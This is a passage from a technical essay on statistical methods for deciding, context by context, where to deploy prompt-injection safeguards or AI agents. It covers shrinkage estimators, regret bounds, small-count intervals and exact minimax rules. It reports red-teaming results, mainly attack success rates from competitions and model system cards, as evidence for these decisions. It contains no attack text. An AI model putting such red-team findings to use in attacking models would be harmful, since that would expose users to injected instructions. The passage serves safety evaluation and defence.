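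An earlier competition, with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models, found larger differences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates from 7.0% for setting a model's objectives against each other to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality. For prohibited actions, the rate was 4.2% when attackers addressed the model directly and 36.8% when the attack arrived in third-party content. The overall rate was 12.7%, but the competition's 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to 3.4%, so the published rates must use a denominator other than total attempts. A developer should check what each source counts before comparing rates.

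Attack success rates are only indirect evidence for choosing κ, because κ limits how much the safeguard's benefit differs between contexts. System cards that report results with and without safeguards are better evidence. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that all 200 attempts in a coding setting failed even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by 21.5 percentage points in the graphical interface but had no successful attacks to prevent in the coding setting.

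The table lists these results alongside the cuts in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column gives the smallest κ that would allow the differences shown, ignoring noise.

| Comparison | Measure | Values (points) | Largest distance from their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, three settings | Attack success | 4.8, 3.1, 2.5 | 1.3 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, four kinds of violation | Attack success | 17.1, 15.9, 8.9, 7.0 | 5.2 |
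| Claude Fable 5.1, three surfaces | Cut from safeguards | 7.2, 2.6, 0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, stronger coding attacker | Cut from safeguards | 44.1, 2.6, 0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, two settings, 200 attempts | Cut from safeguards | 21.5, 0 | 10.8 |

These figures don't support any one value of κ. The Fable rows are the most informative, because changing the attacker in one context raises the distance from 3.9 to 28.5 points. A developer therefore has to choose κ for a particular kind of attacker, and an attacker who adapts to the target may require a much larger κ than a fixed list of attacks.

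Results from earlier models also go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reports that in a browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Anthropic says that, among its agent safety tests, its next Opus model, Opus 5, improved most on resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the model in 129 browser scenarios.

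The share of attacks that a safeguard stops may carry over between models better than the percentage-point drop in the attack success rate. Anthropic tested its browser safeguards on four models, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts in each condition.

| Model | Attack success, model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards | Points gained by the improved safeguards | Share of successful attacks they stopped |
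|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 11.8 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 11.9 | 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 9.6 | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6.6 | 83% |

The gain in percentage points is almost twice as large for Sonnet 4.5 as for Opus 4.5, mainly because Opus 4.5 was harder to attack to begin with. The share of successful attacks stopped is nearly the same for both models. That share varied more with the older safeguards, which stopped 22% of successful attacks on Sonnet 4 and only 5% on Opus 4.5.

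### From a range of κ to a decision

Since no source gives one defensible value, the developer should work with a range. Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, recommend something similar for confidence intervals, which is to report them for several values of the constant that the data can't determine. For the safeguard, the procedure is:

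1. Before testing, write down the smallest and largest plausible κ, using earlier models and larger tests.
2. After testing, find the κ at which each context's decision flips.
3. Report which decisions are the same across the whole range and which are not.
4. For the rest, run more trials or decide on other grounds.

The first step is easier if the developer splits the safeguard's effect into two parts. The cut in attack success is the success rate without the safeguard times the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard stops. In the example these are 30% and 53%, for a cut of 16 points. Suppose a larger test of an earlier model found that both figures stayed within 5 percentage points of their averages across contexts. A context at the top of both ranges would have a cut of 0.35 × 0.583, or 20.4 points. That is 4.4 points more than the cut in the example, so κ should be about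 4.4. If both figures stayed within 2.5 points, κ would be about 2.1.

The earlier test has to be large because noise makes contexts look more different than they are. Even if the true benefit were the same in every context, a test with 1,000 attacks on each side in each context would typically put the largest of the eight distances from the average at about 3 points. A developer who set κ directly from those results would set it too high.

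For the second step, start with the weight at which the shrunken estimate is exactly zero. When the average estimate is positive and the context's own is negative, this is

$$w = \frac{\bar{\hat\theta}}{\bar{\hat\theta}-\hat\theta_k} ,$$

which gives 0.6 for translation and 0.75 for summaries. The flip point is the κ whose best weight equals this figure, or 3.7 and 4.3 points here. A context whose own estimate has the same sign as the average has no flip point.

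If the plausible range for κ is 2.1 to 4.4, the developer can report that six contexts should get the safeguard at any value in that range, and that the decision for the other two depends on κ. Colleagues who disagree about where κ falls in the range then know that their disagreement affects only those two decisions.

The flip points are noisy, so it isn't worth arguing over whether κ is 3.6 or 3.8. One more successful attack in translation with the safeguard on would have lowered translation's flip point to about 3.1, and one fewer would have raised it to about 4.4.

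A developer who must decide now can compare the harm from setting κ too low with the harm from setting it too high. Setting it too high never raises maximum regret above the separate rule's 1.4 points, but setting it too low has no such ceiling, because good results elsewhere can then outweigh any bad result. That favours the upper end of the range, where the safeguard is left out of both contexts. However, a developer who considers exposed users worse than an unnecessary safeguard can lower the threshold for deploying it, as in the single-context case. At κ = 4.4 the weight is about 0.77, which gives −0.2 for summaries and −1.7 for translation. Both values are close enough to zero for a modest preference for caution to reverse the decision.

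### Testing until the choice of κ stops mattering

More trials don't reveal κ quickly, but they make it less important. The rule ignores the other contexts once κ is at least 0.752(1 − 1/K)σ. Turning this around gives the number of attacks on each side of each context at which the developer can stop worrying about any κ above a chosen value:

$$n = \left\{0.752\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\right\}^2 \frac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{\kappa^2} ,$$

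where a and b are the attack success rates without and with the safeguard, and κ is a proportion, so that 2 points is 0.02.

| Smallest plausible κ (points) | Attacks on each side of each context | Total for eight contexts | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,430 | 22,900 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 360 | 5,800 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 90 | 1,400 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 40 | 640 | 1.5 |

With 360 attacks on each side, someone who believes κ is 2 and someone who believes it is 10 will make the same decisions from the same results. Those decisions can still be wrong, because the separate rule makes mistakes too.

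Learning κ itself would take far more testing. The developer would need about 21,500 attacks on each side in each context to measure all eight distances from the average to within one point, with 95% confidence. It would no longer need κ after far fewer attacks than that.

The developer can run fewer attacks in total by adding them only where the decision is in doubt. Raising translation and summaries from 50 attacks on each side to 360 takes 1,240 more attacks, compared with 4,960 for all eight contexts. But the developer picked these two for their poor results, which are probably due in part to bad luck, and combining the old and new attacks would carry some of that bad luck into the final estimate. Using only 360 new attacks on each side avoids this but requires another 200 attacks in total.

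Safer models need more testing. If κ and the success rates in the example all fell to a third of their values, the requirement for κ would rise from 360 attacks on each side to about 1,300, because the differences that matter would shrink more than the noise in the estimates.

The developer could use Pilditch's stopping tool to decide when each context has enough trials, but its default target, an interval 5 percentage points wide, is stricter than this problem requires. Reaching that target with a simple random sample would take about 1,600 attacks without the safeguard and 900 with it, well beyond 360. The developer could set a wider target, but the tool's rule for measured success rates below 1% is worth keeping. In that range, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so it doesn't stop early just because no attack has worked yet.

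### Shrinking toward a group or a prediction

So far, every context's estimate has shrunk toward the average of all eight, and κ has had to be large enough to allow for every reason the contexts might differ. If the developer knows some of those reasons in advance, it can build them into the target and use a smaller κ for the remaining differences.

Ishihara and Kurisu allow any target that is a weighted sum of the estimates, $\hat\xi_k = \sum_j \omega_{k,j}\hat\theta_j$, provided the analyst knows the weights $\omega_{k,j}$ beforehand. The target can be a group average, an average weighted by traffic, or a prediction from a regression. The assumption becomes $|\theta_k-\xi_k|\le\kappa$, where $\xi_k$ is the same weighted sum of the true benefits. The developer then minimises the same bound as before, with the standard deviation of the new mix in place of the old one:

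$$\tilde s_k^2(w)=\left\{w^2+2w(1-w)\,\omega_{k,k}\right\}\sigma_k^2+(1-w)^2\sum_{j}\omega_{k,j}^2\sigma_j^2 .$$

Suppose that, before the tests, the developer had divided the contexts into those where the model takes actions and those where it only writes text. The action contexts (coding, the browser agent, the email agent and spreadsheets) average +9 points, and the text contexts (support chat, summaries, translation and medical information) average +3. The estimates for translation and summaries would then shrink toward +3 instead of +6, so these two contexts would lose the safeguard at lower values of κ.

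| Target | Translation's flip point | Summaries' flip point | κ at which shrinkage stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Average of own group of four | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

κ has a different meaning in each row. In the second, it is the largest distance between a context and its group's average, which should be smaller than the overall κ if the grouping is good. A developer who thinks the overall κ is 4 would leave the safeguard out of translation. If the same developer thinks that contexts within a group differ from its average by at most 2 points, it would add the safeguard to translation, with a shrunken estimate of about +0.6.

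A regression extends this to features with more than two values. The most promising feature is probably the attack success rate without the safeguard, since Anthropic's improved safeguards stopped a similar share of attacks on all four models. The developer should measure that rate in separate tests, because if the same 50 attacks were reused, the same chance error would affect both the estimate and the prediction.

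Each extra feature has a price. With equal standard errors and an ordinary regression, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde s_k(w)=\sigma\sqrt{w^2+(1-w^2)\,h_k} ,$$

where $h_k = \omega_{k,k}$ is the share of a context's own estimate in its prediction. For the average of all eight contexts h is 1/8, and for a group of four it is 1/4. In general, the values of $h_k$ average the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of contexts. With four coefficients and eight contexts, half of each prediction comes from the context's own data on average, so there is much less noise to remove. With eight coefficients the regression reproduces the raw estimates, and shrinking toward it changes nothing.

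A context with unusual features also has a high $h_k$. If the browser agent were much easier to attack than anything else, its prediction would depend mostly on its own result, and the other seven results would provide little information about it.

Eight contexts can therefore support one feature or two groups, and not much more. The developer also has to choose the feature or groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, translation could be grouped with either the low scorers or the high ones, and that choice could determine whether it gets the safeguard.

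Another approach uses the distance between contexts instead of groups. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, a policy maker runs an experiment at one site and uses the result to choose for others. Thirteen features describe each site, and the effects at two sites can differ by at most a constant C times the distance between their features. The limit is therefore tighter for more similar sites, whereas Θ(κ) treats every pair alike. With this limit, results from the email agent would count for more in a calendar tool than in translation, even if nobody had tested the calendar tool. The developer would still have to choose C without help from the trials, and would also have to decide how to measure the distance between an email agent and a calendar tool.

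## When one context is much worse than the rest

Suppose a developer is now deciding where to release a new agent instead of where to add a safeguard. The net benefit is then what users gain from the agent minus the damage attackers do through it. It is +8 points in seven contexts and −8 in the eighth, the same pattern as in the James–Stein example, and each estimate still has a standard error of 8.1 points. The developer sets κ at 2 points, a limit that holds for the seven contexts but is badly wrong for the eighth.

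The true average is (7 × 8 − 8)/8, or +6. The seven good contexts are each 2 points above it, and the bad one is 14 points below it.

At κ = 2 the weight is 0.26, so the shrunken estimate for the bad context centres on

$$0.26 \times (-8) + 0.74 \times 6 \approx +2.4 ,$$

with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. It comes out positive with probability Φ(2.36/3.49), or 75%. In a good context the estimate centres on +6.5, and the developer wrongly holds the agent back in only 3% of rounds. Average regret is

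$$\frac{7 \times 8 \times 0.031 + 8 \times 0.751}{8} \approx 0.97 .$$

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Rule | Bad context gets the agent | Each good context goes without it | Expected loss in the bad context (points) | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (weight 1) | 16% | 16% | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Shrinkage, κ = 4 (weight 0.68) | 28% | 11% | 2.2 | 1.02 |
| Shrinkage, κ = 2 (weight 0.26) | 75% | 3% | 6.0 | 0.97 |
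| Pooled (weight 0) | 98% | 2% | 7.9 | 1.11 |

The separate rule has the highest average regret of the four rules, and shrinkage with a weight of 0.26 has the lowest. Switching from the separate rule to shrinkage lowers regret by about 1.1 points in each of the seven good contexts and raises it by 4.7 points in the bad one. The seven reductions add up to more than the increase, so average regret falls even though the developer releases a harmful agent in three rounds out of four.

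The ranking depends on counting both kinds of loss equally. If a point lost through wrongful deployment counts h times as much as a point lost by holding back, average regret is 1.14 + 0.16h under the separate rule and 0.22 + 0.75h at a weight of 0.26. The two are equal when

$$h = \frac{1.14-0.22}{0.75-0.16} \approx 1.6 .$$

That is a mild preference for caution, since a 5% significance test implies a weight of 102. The weight of 0.68 is much more robust. Its average regret is only 0.05 points higher than the best in the table, and the separate rule does better only when h reaches about 3.4. A developer who suspects that one context is unlike the others can therefore avoid most of the harm by choosing a larger κ, which raises average regret only slightly.

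Ishihara and Kurisu report that their rule is robust to a wrong choice of κ. This example is consistent with that, because the rule still has lower average regret than the separate rule when κ is too small by a factor of seven. But they measure robustness by regret summed over all groups, which doesn't show how the regret is distributed among them.

### Why safeguards and models differ

When the average across contexts is positive, shrinkage makes it easier to approve deployment in contexts whose own results are poor. For a safeguard, the resulting mistake is adding a filter where its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, while for a model it is deploying an agent where attackers do more damage than the agent is worth.

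Translation's own estimate was −4 points, but at κ = 2 the good results in other contexts raised it to +3.4. Adding a filter to translation on that basis is cautious. If the same eight estimates had described the release of an agent, the developer would have launched it in translation because it did well in coding and browsing, even though it appeared harmful in the translation trials.

When the average is negative, the cautious and incautious cases swap. If every sign in the example is reversed, a safeguard loses 8 points in seven contexts and gains 8 in one. At a weight of 0.26, the developer would leave the one context that needs the safeguard unprotected in 75% of rounds. If the developer is deploying a model instead of a safeguard, the same mistake withholds a useful product from one group of users. That is a real loss, but the developer can usually correct it later.

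Lifting a restriction is the same kind of decision as releasing a model. If a developer dropped the permission prompt on financial sites because users of other sites manage well without it, they would be extending access to a doubtful context based on good results elsewhere.

### Pooled thresholds in practice

No published study seems to have tested Ishihara and Kurisu's rule on a set of AI deployments with one bad context. But there is recent evidence on a related practice, in which a developer sets one threshold on pooled data and applies it to every group.

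*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either acts on an answer or passes the question to a person. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up similar past debates and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right. It acts if the bound is high enough.

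The user sets a budget, the largest acceptable share of questions that end in a wrong action. Wang and colleagues set it at a multiple of the models' usual error rate, chosen on pooled training data so that the system would use at most 10% of the budget. On held-out questions, the system used 12% of the budget on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, and 9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

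They then applied the same multiples to 18 subgroups (eight subjects and ten reasoning tasks). Law and three reasoning tasks used 24% to 28% of their budgets, and seven other subgroups used 8% to 14%. In the remaining seven, the system deferred every question.

Those percentages make the four subgroups look better than they were, because each budget grew with the subgroup's own error rate. The budget for law was 80% of questions. The system acted on 74% of law questions and got 27% of those wrong, so about 20% of all law questions ended in a wrong action, compared with 4.4% across all of MMLU-Pro. One reasoning task had a budget of 119%, which no system could exceed.

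In another check, Wang and colleagues split the answers from the pooled runs by subject, and accuracy on the questions acted on was between 91.5% and 96.8% in every subject. This suggests much of the problem came from scaling the budget to each subgroup's error rate, which allows the most mistakes where the models are weakest. A developer would make the same mistake by accepting, for example, twice the current attack success rate in every context.

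*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor performance on one group can go unnoticed until that group's share grows. Three small language models answered science questions only when their uncertainty was below a threshold. To keep the error rate under 10%, the researchers set this threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard.

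With one threshold for all questions, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47%, 32% and 15% of 500 resamples for the three models. Separate thresholds for each difficulty level reduced these shares to 0%, 0% and 11%. The single threshold had been too lenient on hard questions, but the easy ones had offset the extra errors. In the safeguard example, the equivalent would be a growing share of traffic in the one bad context.

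Medical prediction has the same problem, and the group with the least reliable predictions is often the one at greatest risk. Conformal prediction gives a range or set of possible answers, built to contain the truth in a chosen share of cases. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of people aged 60 and over. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of Alzheimer's predictions, conformal predictions for the group at highest risk contained the truth less often than intended in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target, although the overall rate was as intended.

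### Limiting the harm in any one context

In this example, raising the deployment threshold works badly when applied to a shrunken estimate, although it does help prevent wrongful release when there is only one context. A developer who releases the agent only when the shrunken estimate exceeds 3.3 points still releases it in the bad context 39% of the time and withholds it from each good context 18% of the time. The separate rule makes each of these errors 16% of the time.

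A better remedy is to limit how far the other contexts can move an estimate. Call the limit D. However good the average is, the developer then releases the agent in a context only if that context's own estimate is at least −D. If the true net benefit is −t, this happens with probability at most Φ((D − t)/σ), so the expected loss from wrongful release in that context is at most

$$\max_{t\ge 0}\; t\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D-t}{\sigma}\right) = \sigma\,\eta(D/\sigma) .$$

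This is the same function η as before, applied here to protect one context. With D at 4 points, the largest expected loss in that context is 2.5 points, whatever happens in the other seven. A developer who will accept an expected loss of up to 2 points in any context should set D at about 2.4. Without a limit on movement or a correct κ, the loss has no upper limit, because a high enough average can outweigh any bad result.

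Statisticians call this limited translation, and Bradley Efron and Carl Morris developed it for estimation in the 1970s. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) illustrates the trade-off for a single estimate shrunk toward zero. If the estimate can move by at most half a standard error, its expected squared error is at most 25% above the raw estimate's, and is 42% of the raw estimate's when the true value is zero. In the example with eight contexts, four points is also about half a standard error.

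The next table compares the remedies when one context is bad and when every context has a true net benefit of +6. All the shrinkage rules use a weight of 0.26.

| Rule | Bad context gets the agent | Average regret, one bad context | Average regret, all eight at +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 16% | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Shrinkage | 75% | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Shrinkage, threshold of 3.3 | 39% | 1.64 | 1.32 |
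| Shrinkage, movement limited to 4 points | 31% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Shrinkage among seven, one context kept separate | 16% | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Limiting the movement to 4 points cuts wrongful release in the bad context by more than half and lowers average regret. But regret in the last column rises from 0.26 to 0.71 points, because the limit sometimes blocks the agent in a good context that had an unlucky round of tests. Shrinkage is meant to prevent that mistake.

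The approach in the last row of the table does best when one context is bad, but the developer must know in advance which one it is. Ishihara and Kurisu's method allows this approach because it can give a known outlier zero weight in the target. The estimates for the other seven contexts then shrink toward an average of +8, which the outlier no longer lowers, and the decision for the outlier depends only on its own trials. A similar hybrid worked best in the cardiovascular study, which kept the pooled calibration for the youngest group and calibrated the others separately.

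The developer has to decide which contexts to set aside before seeing the results. If all eight contexts were really at +6, the lowest of the eight estimates would still be negative in 88% of rounds. A developer who set aside the worst performer each time and judged it on its own data would withhold the agent from a good context in nearly all of those rounds. It is safer to set a context aside for a reason known beforehand, such as an agent's power to spend money or a tool's use by children.

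### Giving severe harm more weight

A count of failures can also hide a bad context because it treats minor and serious failures alike. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of unsafe responses, sorts adversarial questions into seven top-level categories. Illegal activities would rank as the safest category by its rate of unsafe answers, which was the lowest at 18.3%, but it had the highest rate of answers that would give a user practical help in doing harm, at 13.3%.

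The natural correction is to count severe harm more heavily when calculating the net benefit. But if a successful attack in one context does twice the damage, doubling its weight also doubles the standard error of the estimated damage, from 8.1 points to about 16. Because the rule shrinks noisier estimates more, this context's own estimate would have a weight below 0.05 at κ = 2, and the developer would decide the most dangerous case almost entirely on evidence from safer ones.

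The developer can address this in two ways. The first is to give the dangerous context a larger κ than the rest, which is possible because the regret bound has a separate term for each context. With a standard error of 16 points, a κ of about 10.7 is enough to make the decision in that context depend only on its own trials. The second is to run more attacks in that context. Four times as many would bring the standard error back to 8.1 points.

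### What guarantees for every context cost

Some developers will want a firmer assurance than a ceiling on expected loss, such as 95% confidence that attack success is below 10% in each context. If no attacks succeed, this takes 29 attempts per context, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. To have 95% confidence in all eight contexts at once, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error by eight, which raises the requirement to 49 attempts per context. Fifty attacks per context would be just enough, but only if none succeeded.

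Requiring a guarantee to hold for every group also makes language models less useful. When Salem and colleagues required every group to stay within the error budget simultaneously, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for one model and from 70% to 48% for another. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) likewise notes that stronger guarantees for groups typically lead to more abstentions.

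Wang and colleagues prove that their system can control wrong actions in each group if it uses only that group's past debates. One drawback is that dividing the data leaves fewer debates per group, which makes the lower bounds less informative. When the researchers cut the number of past debates on MMLU-Pro from 5,319 to 1,329, the share of questions the system acted on fell from 27% to 0.1%.

Treating groups separately can make them less equal. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) examines 12 groups defined by race and education, with a target of 90%. Calibrating each group separately raised the worst-served group from 86.7% to 92.5%, but it also raised groups that were already above the target, and the overall gap between groups widened. The paper attributes this partly to noise from the small number of people in each group. The same kind of noise makes the separate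 rule unreliable with 50 attacks a side, so a developer who abandons pooling to protect one context may only move the mistakes to other contexts.

### The case for the average

There are good reasons to accept the average criterion anyway. Statisticians have defended it since 1950, when Herbert Robbins introduced compound decision theory, which treats many separate decisions of the same form as one problem. Zhang explains in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* that letting each decision depend on all the data can greatly reduce the total loss. Efron and Morris (1975) give an extreme case in which an analyst has a correct initial guess for each of k quantities. Shrinking toward those guesses cuts the total expected squared error from k to 2, measured in units of the variance of one estimate.

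The total is the right measure when the same people bear the gains and losses. For example, someone who uses the agent for coding, email, browsing and translation during a week experiences something close to the average over contexts.

The average can also be fair to people who each use only one context, if nobody can tell beforehand which context is bad. Each of the eight then has a one-in-eight chance of being the bad one. Before the tests, a user of any of them faces an expected loss of 1.30 points under the separate rule and 0.97 under shrinkage with a weight of 0.26, and would reasonably choose shrinkage. Protecting the bad context requires caution in all eight, which gives users of each of the other seven a one-in-six chance of missing a useful product.

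This argument holds, however, only if the developer has no reason to suspect one context more than another. Efron distinguishes statisticians who want an overall measure of accuracy from those interested in individual inferences, and a developer with specific reasons to worry about medical information belongs with the second group. It already has reason to suspect that its medical users are in the bad context, so it can't treat all users as equally likely to be there. The developer should keep the medical context out of the average, or at least limit how far the other results can raise the medical estimate.

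## Rare failures, small counts and shared errors

Every weight calculated so far depends on Ishihara and Kurisu's assumptions that the estimates are normal and independent, with known standard errors. These assumptions are reasonable for the safeguard example, where attackers succeeded 30% of the time without the safeguard and 14% with it. The normal approximation fails when attacks almost never succeed, and independence fails when contexts share attacks, testers or a grader.

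### A context where no attack succeeds

Suppose a developer will release an agent in a context only if fewer than 3% of attacks succeed there. The net benefit, in points, is then 3 minus the attack success rate. Testers run 50 attacks in each of eight contexts and record 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 successes. The total is 24 successes in 400 attacks, or 6%, so the average estimated net benefit is −3 points. The developer believes the contexts are very similar and sets κ at 1 point.

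The usual standard error of a success rate $\hat p$ from n trials is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which is zero if no attack succeeds. The table compares the results when the developer calculates the weights using this formula and when the developer uses one standard error for all eight contexts, based on the pooled rate of 6%.

| Successes in 50 | Estimated net benefit | Standard error from own rate | Weight | Shrunken estimate | Shrunken estimate with pooled standard error |
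|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 0 | 1 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | +1 | 2.0 | 0.77 | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| 3 | −3 | 3.4 | 0.34 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 6 | −9 | 4.6 | 0.15 | −3.9 | −5.0 |

If the developer calculates each context's standard error from that context's own rate, it releases the agent in the two contexts with the fewest successful attacks. A context with no successful attacks gets a weight of 1 even at κ = 0, where the developer has assumed that all eight rates are equal and that the other 350 attacks are as relevant as the context's own.

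The rule also favours release when the count isn't zero. A lucky run of failed attacks lowers both the estimated rate and its standard error, so the rule gives the most weight to estimates from lucky contexts. An unlucky run raises both, so the rule pulls the high estimate further down toward the average.

Fifty failed attacks are weaker evidence than a standard error of zero implies. If the true rate is q, all 50 fail with probability $(1-q)^{50}$. The highest rate at which this still happens 5% of the time satisfies

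$$(1-q)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

At that rate, releasing the agent would lose 2.8 points. Such results are also common when there are many contexts. If the true rate were 6% in all eight, 31% of test rounds would include at least one context with no successes.

### Better standard errors

The simplest repair, shown in the table's last column, is to compute every context's standard error from the pooled rate. At a pooled rate of 6%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94/50}$, or 3.4 points, and every context gets a weight of 0.34. The developer then withholds the agent everywhere, and would deploy it in the context with no successes only if κ were above about 1.3.

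This repair assumes that the contexts have similar rates, an assumption the developer has already accepted by setting κ at 1. If the rates might differ a lot, the developer needs a standard error that is based on the context's own trials and doesn't fall to zero.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, provides one. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at p instead of at the observed rate. For no successes in n trials, this means $p \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives an upper limit of

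$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{53.84} \approx 7.1\%.$$

This upper limit is higher than 5.8% because it belongs to a two-sided interval. Dividing half the interval's width by 1.96 gives a rough standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. With a uniform prior, y successes in n trials give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y. For 0 in 50, its mean is 1.9% and its standard deviation is also 1.9 points. If there are no successes in 50 trials with a safeguard and none in 50 without it, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points instead of zero.

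Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gave intervals wider than necessary.

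Those averages include many rates near 50%, where the usual formula works best. Red-team data are harder for it. With a true attack success rate of 3% and 50 attacks, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time, mainly because it shrinks to a single point at zero whenever no attack succeeds. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 94% of the time.

But a better interval doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the developer replaces the standard error of zero with 1.9 points for the context with no successes, that context's weight at κ = 1 is still 0.81, and the developer still releases the agent there. The 1.9 points describe the noise in a context whose true rate is probably low. If every rate is within a point of an average near 6%, this context's rate is at least about 5%, and the noise at that rate is 3.1 points or more. A developer with a small κ should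 therefore calculate the standard error from the pooled rate.

### A beta-binomial model

A beta-binomial model avoids the choice between pooled and separate standard errors. It assumes that each context's true rate comes from a beta distribution with mean m, and that the number of successes is binomial given that rate. A second parameter, M, sets how similar the contexts are. The updated estimate for a context with y successes in n attacks is

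$$\frac{Mm+y}{M+n},$$

so the other contexts count for as much as M extra attacks with a success rate of m. No normal approximation is involved, and a count of zero needs no special treatment.

With m at 6%, the context with no successes has an estimated rate of 0.06M/(M + 50), which is below the 3% limit only if M is less than 50. The true rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(M+1)}$ across contexts, which is 3.3 percentage points when M is 50. The developer therefore releases the agent only if it believes the standard deviation is larger than that.

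The eight counts give a rough estimate of M. Their variance is 4.0, compared with 2.82 for binomial counts with a common rate of 6%. Under the model, the ratio of these variances should be about 1 + (n − 1)/(M + 1), which gives an M of about 116. With this M, the estimated rate is 4.2%, and the developer withholds the agent.

However, counts at least this spread out would occur in 19% of rounds even if all the rates were equal, so the data provide little information about M or κ. The model also treats the contexts as interchangeable before testing. Pilditch chose a hierarchical model with normally distributed log-odds for the same kind of data, because the beta-binomial was less reliable to compute in simulations.

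### Exact rules for small samples

Another repair is to drop the normal approximation and find the minimax-regret rule for the counts themselves. Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, describe the rule for choosing between an option with a known success rate and a new one tested N times. Here the known option is to withhold the agent, which is worth the same as releasing it at an attack success rate of 3%. The calculation has three steps:

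1. Consider only rules with a cutoff: release the agent if fewer than k attacks succeed, withhold it if more do, and release it with some probability if exactly k do.
2. For each rule, use binomial probabilities to find the largest regret from wrongful release and the largest from wrongly holding back.
3. Choose the cutoff and the probability that make these two equal.

With 50 attacks, the developer releases the agent if none succeed, releases it with about 67% probability if one succeeds, and withholds it if two or more do. The largest regret under this rule is 0.44 points. It is about a third higher, at 0.58 points, under the simpler rule of releasing whenever the observed rate of successful attacks is below 3%. Manski and Tetenov found the simple rule closer to the best one, but the known option in their examples had a success rate of 25% or 75%, far from 0% and 100%.

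The exact rule is more cautious with smaller samples. After ten attacks with no successes, it releases the agent with only 54% probability, because ten failed attacks would be common even at a success rate well above 3%. With no successes, the rule is certain to release the agent only after 29 attacks.

If both success rates are unknown and each side has the same number of trials, choosing the side with the better result is the exact minimax-regret rule, with a coin toss for ties. *ELEVEN* (Schlag, 2006) calculates that 11 tests are enough to keep the maximum error to 5%. The normal formula gives nearly the same maximum, 0.17 standard errors or 5.1 percentage points, because the worst case has success rates near 50%. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) finds that choosing the better result is often close to the exact rule, but differs from it substantially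 for small samples and some test designs.

Some red teams grade the severity of a failure between 0 and 1 instead of recording a yes or no. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, describes a trick for handling such scores and credits it to Schlag. The analyst replaces each score with the result of a weighted coin toss, so that a score of 0.3 becomes a 1 with 30% probability and a 0 otherwise, and then applies the rule for yes-or-no outcomes.

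Here, these rules are exact only for a single context with no information from the other seven. They lead to releasing the agent after 50 failed attacks, whereas the beta-binomial model leads to withholding it because attackers succeeded more often in other contexts. The rules also have no simple formula for more complicated tests. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* computes close approximations for yes-or-no outcomes when the two options have different numbers of trials.

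### Repeated attempts on the same prompt

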